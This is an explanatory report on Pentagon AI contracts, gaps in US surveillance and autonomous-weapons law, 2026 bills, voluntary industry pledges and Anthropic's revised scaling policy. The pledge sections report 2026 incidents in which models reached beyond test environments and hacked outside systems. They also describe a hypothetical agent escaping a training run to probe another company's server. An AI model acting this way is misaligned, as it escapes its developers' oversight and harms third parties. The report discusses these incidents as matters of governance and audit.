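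The Pentagon deliberately denied its vendors a veto. At the 24 February meeting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He could insist on this because the Pentagon had several suppliers, and a developer has little to bargain with when the Pentagon can use another company's model during a dispute. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said of the Google deal that avoiding dependence on one vendor was a priority.

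### OpenAI's control over its own safeguards

OpenAI is right that its deployment fixes a weakness in Anthropic's, which depended on the Pentagon to respect the contract. If OpenAI runs the filters and its cleared engineers see how people use the system, it has some chance of noticing a breach. It says it would then be entitled to end the contract.

If an analyst uploads a table of phone locations and asks which devices met at a certain place, a filter can't easily tell whether the phones' owners are Americans, whether an agency bought the data, or whether a court approved the search. The engineers might know more, but they would be working on a secret project for a customer that could ask for their replacement.

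OpenAI's argument about weapons also has a gap. The company argues that its cloud-only contract excludes fully autonomous weapons because they need a model on the device. A drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio link does need one. But a weapon with a reliable connection could take instructions from a model in a distant data centre, and a cloud model could choose targets for weapons guided by simpler software. In such cases the protection comes from OpenAI's filters and the contract, which refers back to Pentagon policy.

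The larger threat to OpenAI's arrangement came in June, when Trump signed a directive on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) instructs agencies to make sure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on. A supplier that runs its own filters and can tighten them whenever it chooses has that ability.

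OpenAI could keep the filters if the Pentagon approves them, but it would then no longer have the full discretion its argument depends on. The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this requirement as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. OpenAI has not announced any change to its agreement in response to the memorandum.

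The September ruling against Anthropic supports the same conclusion, because under the majority's reading, a company-run filter that blocks a military request probably counts as manipulation. The Pentagon tolerates OpenAI's safeguards for now, but if it changes its mind, it has legal grounds to exclude the company.

### What surveillance law allows

A clause that permits all lawful uses allows anything the law does not forbid. American surveillance law has several gaps, because legislators and judges wrote most of it to control how the government obtains information. Much less of it restricts what officials may do with information they already hold.

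Under the Fourth Amendment, officials usually need a warrant to search a home or read someone's messages. For decades the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for records they hand to a company, such as the numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it made an exception, ruling that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a suspect's location history from a phone company. The government has interpreted the ruling to apply when it compels a company to hand over data, but not when it buys data that anyone could buy. The Supreme Court has not ruled on that interpretation.

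The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) requires a court order for most intelligence wiretaps on people in the United States. A 2008 amendment continued to allow the kind of warrantless surveillance of targets abroad that Yahoo had challenged. FISA regulates interception and demands on companies, so it does not cover an agency's purchases from data brokers.

Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1981, governs much of the intelligence work that FISA leaves out. It allows agencies to collect information about Americans only for certain purposes and under procedures that the attorney general approves. The Pentagon's procedures treat information as publicly available if the public can obtain it by subscription or purchase, which includes much of what data brokers sell. They also forbid intelligence staff to collect information on Americans solely to monitor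 activities that the First Amendment protects. These rules constrain the agencies, but a president can amend the order without Congress's approval.

OpenAI's February clause on private information cites all three of these sources of law, along with Pentagon directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose". The NSPM-11 memorandum also forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but it does not change the definition of unlawful. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

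### A million phones

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence office wants to find people who may be helping a foreign government. It buys a year of location and web browsing records for a million Americans and has an AI model combine them. Different laws apply at each step.

1. *Apps and websites collect the records.* Their users have usually agreed to this in terms that few of them read. The FTC can act against a company that deceived its users, as it did against OkCupid, but that case would be against the company and would not stop the government from using the data.
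2. *A broker sells the records to the office.* A 1986 statute, the Stored Communications Act, forbids phone and internet providers to give customer records to the government without legal process. It generally does not cover a broker that obtained its data from apps. The government regards the purchase as lawful without a warrant.
3. *The model works out who the people are.* The broker has removed the names, but a phone that spends every night at one address probably belongs to someone who lives there, and property records show who that is. No federal statute clearly forbids this step.
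4. *The model writes a profile of each person.* It can infer that someone attends a mosque, visits a cancer clinic and reads about a strike. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records on how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but it makes exceptions, among others for records that a statute authorises. It has no general rule against profiling a million people at once.
5. *The office acts on the profiles.* To read someone's messages, it needs a warrant or a FISA order. The Posse Comitatus Act generally keeps soldiers out of ordinary policing, so the office would have to pass the case to the FBI.

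The clearest prohibitions apply at the last step. By then the office already has a file on everyone in the data, most of whom have done nothing suspicious. Until recently, the labor required for the third and fourth steps gave people some practical protection. If each profile took an analyst a day, a million profiles would take about 4,000 analysts a full year. A model can do the same work much faster, and the legal rules stay the same.

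The office still needs an authorised purpose, and inspectors general and congressional committees can ask what it is. Files on a million people chosen at random would be hard to justify under the Pentagon's own procedures. But searching for foreign agents is an authorised purpose, and the rules leave officials to judge how many innocent people's records they may examine in that search.

The contracts would treat the example differently. OpenAI's March clause seems to forbid the third step, because identifying and following phones is tracking and the clause mentions purchased data. The office might reply that it was tracking foreign agents and that everyone else's records were incidental. If the Pentagon keeps its assurance about intelligence agencies, the office would first need a new agreement with OpenAI. Under Google's reported wording, the office could argue that an analyst's review of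 the results was appropriate human oversight.

In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required intelligence and law enforcement agencies to get a court order for this kind of data instead of buying it. The Senate never voted on the bill.

### What the Pentagon's weapons directive requires

No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, a Department of Defense policy whose current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

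The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who chooses the area, the time and the kind of target for an autonomous weapon may meet this standard without approving each attack. Many people, including some officers, think a person must approve each one. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an army colonel who said so in 2021 and calls him "simply wrong". CSIS, a Washington research institute, was discussing the 2012 version of the directive, but the 2023 revision keeps the standard.

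OpenAI's contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where policy requires human control. If the directive seldom requires human control of an individual attack, the contract seldom bars the model from directing one independently.

The directive requires developers to test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request more input from the operator. Operators must have clear ways to switch its functions on and off, and everyone involved must follow the law of war.

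New autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two stages, before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve at the first, and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Emil Michael holds the research post, so he helps decide which autonomous weapons enter formal development.

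Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review. They include operator-supervised systems that target objects such as missiles to defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, however autonomous they are.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons may become the most important one for language models. A model could propose hundreds of targets an hour while a person approves each one with a click. That person has formally selected the target, even without time to check it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group quoted by Axios, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" because an operator without a few seconds to think "can collapse into a rubber-stamping function". Five seconds seems very little time to decide whether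 to kill someone, but current policy sets no minimum.

The Pentagon can waive or rewrite these rules by itself. The deputy secretary of defence may waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. Another deputy secretary signed the directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the 2023 version an inadequate response to the dangers of such weapons.

NSPM-11 ordered the secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a modest revision and observes that people still cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

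Demand for such weapons is growing. On 30 September Hegseth ordered the department to prepare an autonomous warfare command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the army plans to field autonomous artillery and other "fires", combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by the 2028 fiscal year.

### The bills of 2026

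Members of Congress began drafting limits within weeks of Anthropic's exclusion. On 17 March Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. According to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), the bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, and from killing with autonomous weapons "without human authorization".

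The bill's text is weaker than its press release. Responsible Statecraft quotes it as barring autonomous weapons from killing without supervision and "appropriate levels of human judgment". This wording is largely taken from the directive, which does not require a person to authorise each attack. Putting the wording into a statute would stop a secretary from dropping it, but would not ban fully autonomous weapons.

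Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, went further in June. Her bill would forbid most fully autonomous weapons and the use of AI for domestic surveillance, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. It had no co-sponsors when she announced it, and Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes that act every year to set defence policy, so legislators usually attach measures to it that would fail alone. Senators Adam Schiff and Mark Kelly, also Democrats, put forward their own proposals.

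The Senate Armed Services Committee addressed the subject in its version of the defence act, which it finished on 10 June. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the text comes mainly from a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. Slotkin took that acceptance as a sign that the limits were not controversial.

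The committee's text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but defines what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it chose its targets. The text would turn the directive's review process into law and create a register of failures and near misses. It would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

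Liang identifies two weaknesses. The text's protections for Americans against surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals, so it may leave the purchase and combination of commercial data largely unchanged. It also gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds. If that office lacked the staff to test weapons, a statutory duty to test them would have little effect.

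The House version is weaker. It would require the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave most of the decisions to the department. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had not advanced beyond committee.

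The November elections complicated the negotiations, because Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the main disputes are over military spending and the conflict with Iran, so the AI provisions could fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators are still working on the final act. If they do not finish before the new Congress meets, all of these bills lapse.

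None of the limits proposed in 2026 has become law yet. If one did, it would quickly apply to the Pentagon's use of Gemini, Grok and OpenAI's models, because the Pentagon's contracts allow only lawful uses, and no supplier would have to risk its business by asking for the limit.

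## Company pledges to the White House, 2023 to 2026

Congress has not passed a general law on how developers must train, test and release frontier models either. Instead, Presidents Joe Biden, in July 2023, and Donald Trump, in September 2026, invited the companies to the White House and obtained public promises. Between those dates, the British and South Korean governments obtained a third set at a summit in Seoul. All three sets are voluntary and concern the developers' own conduct.

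### The eight promises of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The promises were to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

Some of the pledges were fairly precise. The companies would give access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, only to staff who needed it for their jobs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The companies would also bring in independent experts to help with red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. The tests had to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, bias, and a model's capacity to control physical systems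 or copy itself.

Other promises were worded so loosely that they were hard to break. Companies said they would "work toward" sharing information about risks, and they committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams and protecting children. A company could arguably have kept such a promise by meeting once with a rival or donating once to a children's charity.

The pledges' narrow scope was another weakness. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that stayed behind the leaders might never release a model the pledges covered. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

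### Scoring the signatories

A year after the first signing, MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done, and six replied. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* summarises the results as showing some progress on red-teaming, cybersecurity and watermarking, but a need for more work on public reporting and on ways for outsiders to report flaws.

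In 2025, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford published the first systematic scoring of the pledges, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which covered all 16 signatories. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping to the original wording. One question was whether a company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, includes its AI systems. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. They disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 answers, largely because the promises were vague, and settled those cases with their co-authors.

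The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. IBM scored 53, Nvidia and Salesforce 50 each, and Cohere 43. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37, and Apple was last with 13. Scores also varied widely between promises.

| Promise | Average score | What explains it |
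|---|---|---|
| Make AI-generated audio and images traceable | 92% | Companies with no audio or image models got full marks automatically |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 64% | Every company described what its model could do |
| Research risks to society | 55% | The wording was so broad that the researchers credited any constructive step |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
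| Red-team new models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

There are two figures for model weights because Palantir gets nothing for this promise in the paper's text but full marks in its detailed tables. Full marks would raise Palantir's total from 37 to 47 per cent. On either figure, companies did worst on this promise, the one that matters most for stopping a thief or a hostile government from copying a dangerous model.

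These scores measure what companies disclose rather than what they do, so a company can get a zero for excellent security that it keeps secret, or the point for a good policy that it publishes and ignores. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help someone steal them. Only the pledge on public reporting required disclosure, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke a pledge.

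A high score is also weak evidence that a company kept its pledges. Meta earned the point on protecting children by working with two child protection organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Salesforce said it had kept the promise on outside reporting because it had a bug bounty programme, but it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems, and the researchers gave it no point.

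The scores also don't show how much the pledges changed what the companies would have done anyway. Companies that sell AI models, for example, already have a commercial reason to advertise what those models can do. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45 per cent, which the researchers thought might reflect how well the promises fitted each group's business. Several of the later signatories did little model development, so a promise to protect model weights had little relevance to them.

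No one was clearly responsible for the pledges once Biden left office. After Trump won the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises, and only some said they would. Inflection said its commitments remained in place, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI but took no action on the pledges.

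### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 had a wider membership than the White House pledges. The first 16 signatories included Zhipu.ai from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Mistral from France. Elon Musk's xAI, which had not joined the White House pledges, also signed. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

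Each company's central promise was to publish a safety framework. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* adds that the thresholds for unacceptable risk were due by the next summit, in France.

The promise to publish a framework is easier to check than most of the 2023 promises, because anyone can see whether a company has published one. However, each company writes its own framework, so a company could fully keep the promise with one that sets high thresholds and requires few safeguards.

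Governments already had some reason to doubt company pledges. At the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the British government's AI safety institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The promise was specific, and the institute had staff ready to use the access.

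### The Accord of September 2026

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. Officials met the leading developers again in August to clear up confusion about the rules, but kept the results private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

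On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of his company SpaceX. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended without signing. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the 2023 and Seoul pledges.

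The accord's terms fit on one page and consist of four layers of controls and audits. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of that page.

1. *Internal controls.* Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment. Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
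2. *An internal team.* The company gives a team the power to check that the controls work and that any problems get fixed.
3. *An external auditor.* An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. *A board committee.* Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose an AI agent finds a way onto the internet during a training run and starts probing another company's server. The internal controls should detect this and raise an alarm. The internal team then confirms that the alarm went off and that engineers have closed the gap. Months later, the auditor might stage a similar escape to see whether the alarm still works. If it doesn't, the directors hear about it and press management to fix it.

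The Accord does not then require the company to stop training the model, tell the government or publish the auditor's finding. Mondaq points out that the text also does not specify what the committee must do about a serious problem.

Under the third layer, an auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". Because the company decides what it intends, a weak control would pass if it worked as designed.

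Mondaq compares the arrangement to the audits common in banking and other regulated industries, where managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they examine, but they apply accounting standards that those companies did not write, and a regulator can discipline them. The Accord sets no standard for the audits, names no agency to supervise the companies, contains no penalties, and does not define who counts as independent.

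Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the legal routes described at the start may still apply to a company that publicly claims to follow it and does not. On 4 October he also announced the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group that will coordinate federal AI policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Its four leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, which could bring a deception case, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case for excluding Anthropic. The companies now have a group in government to answer to, but the Accord gives that group no power over them.

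### The dates set in December

Task force officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on the first deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes much of the White House statement, and the Brazilian news site TNOnline's *EUA* adds details. The companies promised some steps more firmly than others.

| Date | Step | How firm |
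|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timetable for technical controls in critical areas | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | An aim |

The board review is the only step that the companies say they "will aim" to take. Because the Accord is voluntary, it imposes no consequence for either missing an aim or breaking a commitment. But the softer wording gives a company an easy excuse if its directors have not met by February, and it would make a deception claim harder.

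The steps are also in an awkward order, with the auditors due a month before the minimum standards. The companies have set no date for a standard on how to audit, though TNOnline reports that they stressed the importance of developing one. The first auditors will therefore have to agree with each client on what to examine. The roadmap due in December is a plan for technical controls, but the White House gave no date by which all of them must work.

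The companies plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its staff and members know the technology well, but the companies under audit will have a large part in writing the standards.

### The case for pledges

Companies can make pledges quickly. The Accord's clause on hacking came within months of the first incidents, while the limits on military AI that senators proposed in March are still not law. But the companies took more than two months after signing to set dates for the first steps, and they can delay those steps without anyone's permission.

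A public promise can also spread good practices from one company to others. Google and Salesforce published updates on their progress under the 2023 pledges, and Salesforce reported changes that made one of its features produce less toxic output. The researchers who scored the companies praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken, and recommended that other developers do the same. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, which may mean that working together helps, or that large developers with safety teams are the ones that join.

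The strongest argument for the pledges is that they can serve as drafts for legislation. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* (2023), the Center for AI Safety backed the White House promises, hoping binding rules would follow. The signatories of the AI Responsibility Accord accept that it may make sense "over time" to turn their steps into law. Six of the most powerful companies in AI would now find it hard to argue that outside audits are unworkable. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), state laws and the FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, include many of the same principles. But on audits, Illinois and California have already gone further than the pledge: Illinois has passed a law requiring safety audits, and California has created a process for validating AI auditors.

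### The case against

Critics doubt that the promises change much. The companies already take some of the Accord's steps or had promised them before, according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, an Associated Press report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all promised in 2023 to test their models for cyber risks. Anthropic's incidents nevertheless began in its test environments, from which its models reached the internet. The 2023 pledges barely addressed the danger of testing dangerous models. The Accord's ban on unintended access is an improvement, although its monitoring clause mentions only training and deployment.

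The second layer also depends on executives listening to their own staff. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people at OpenAI saw the danger, but none of them had the authority to make its leaders act. The board committee might provide that authority, but only if its members are willing to overrule management.

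Pledges may also take the place of laws. Trump signed the Accord the same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI, and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented working with the companies as the administration's alternative to regulating them. Amodei, by contrast, called the Accord only "a start". Nobody can show that Congress would have acted without the Accord, but officials who oppose regulation can now cite it.

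Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the Accord, so they can release models without hiring an auditor, as can every developer outside the United States. If audits delay releases, the signatories will be tempted to choose an auditor who works quickly.

Cooperation among the signatories carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring warns that regular meetings between competitors to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI developers over an alleged agreement to slow development. A statute requiring the same standards would spare the companies most of this risk, because each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals.

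On the evidence so far, companies most visibly keep pledges that are easy to keep or good for business, such as describing what their models can do. An external audit that finds a serious problem would not be easy or good for business. The first audits have not yet happened, and because the Accord does not require them to be published, the public may have to rely on the companies' own accounts of the results.

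## Promises to pause development, and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic published its own safety framework eight months before the Seoul commitments. Its central promise was to stop training if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, but that summer both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their training.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers only catastrophes. Anthropic (2023) defined these as devastation, directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

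The policy required Anthropic to have certain safeguards ready if a model reached a certain level of capability. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

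Each level required two sets of safeguards. For level 3, Anthropic needed security strong enough before training that anyone without a state's resources would be unlikely to steal the model's weights. Before release, leading experts had to have tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from the model.

Since testing takes time, Anthropic left a margin for error, which helps only if the tests measure the danger correctly. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the computing power behind a model that also counts improvements in training methods. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the level it was worried about. If that level were 60 units of effective compute, the tests would trigger at 10. A model that narrowly passed at 9.9 units would face its next test at 39.6, about two thirds of the level of concern.

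If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the model. If the test proved overcautious, Anthropic could write a better one and resume training. Otherwise it would wait for the safeguards. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock away the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

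The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, explains that the second version widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections.

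OpenAI has a similar clause in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. But OpenAI itself would judge its competitor's safeguards, when it had a commercial reason to find them inadequate.

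Anthropic's promise to pause was never seriously tested. In May 2025 the company switched on its level 3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk from its models was low. They were ready, so it did not have to pause development.

### What Anthropic removed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before 3.0, described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such commitment.

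| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Anthropic stops training or delays release | Anthropic may continue, but must explain its reasoning in a Risk Report |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Requirements for Anthropic, mostly still undefined | Recommendations for the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
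| Future safety work | Driven by the requirements for the next level | Public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic may revise |

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks other developers already create, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. A model is "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

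An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains a narrower promise to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong case for safety. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can show their own models are safe, it will delay to match their safeguards. The promise therefore covers only the situations in which waiting would harm Anthropic least. Anthropic also decides whether either situation has arisen, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

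Anthropic continues to revise the policy often, and lists three more versions between April and the end of May. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) followed on 8 July and still contains the appendix on competitors.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", quoted in CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

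The thresholds had also turned out to be hard to recognise. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests for biological weapons risk. It could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing the tests did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. A company that paused on evidence like this would have trouble persuading others to join it.

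Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, gives a less obvious reason. The policy would have required a very damaging pause if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that this created enormous pressure to conclude that no model had. He does not think Anthropic gave in to the pressure, but he had felt it and wanted to remove it.

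Karnofsky also argues that a safety target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The old policy led Anthropic to build much stronger defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. This required many teams with other priorities to cooperate, and he doubts they would have done so without something like the policy. But protecting model weights from the most capable states seemed unachievable. He thinks the only way to do it within about two years was to pause development, possibly for years, or to restrict the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

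Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive on closer reading. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. But they still saw a loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and a report that admits unacceptable risk and then justifies a release will cause much less alarm. They also pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

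Other critics cared more about whether Anthropic had misled people. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, although it could always revise the policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, said he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had had more faith in the policy to begin with, as quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, took the change as a sign that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because safety methods were not keeping up (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*).

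Karnofsky's point about pressure is good, but it doesn't show that promises to pause are a mistake. The pressure came from Anthropic having to judge whether it must itself stop. An outside judge would remove much of that conflict of interest while keeping the promise to pause. Anthropic seems to agree in principle, since it writes that ideally third parties would govern all the relevant developers. However, no company can set that up for its competitors.

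### The meeting on the same day

Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day that Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, and several news outlets reported the two events together. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* described the timing of the two events, which it said "arguably paint a chilling picture" together.

No source establishes a link between Anthropic's change to its scaling policy and its talks with the Pentagon. An early version of CNN's report, which CP24 carried, said it was not clear that the two were related. In a later version, which KRDO published, an unnamed source familiar with the matter called the change "separate and unrelated" to the talks. Karnofsky wrote that he had been pushing for the new policy for about a year. The scaling policy covers how Anthropic develops its models, while the limits that Hegseth wanted removed were in its usage policy for military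 customers, and Anthropic kept those limits two days later.

### Two developers and a choice

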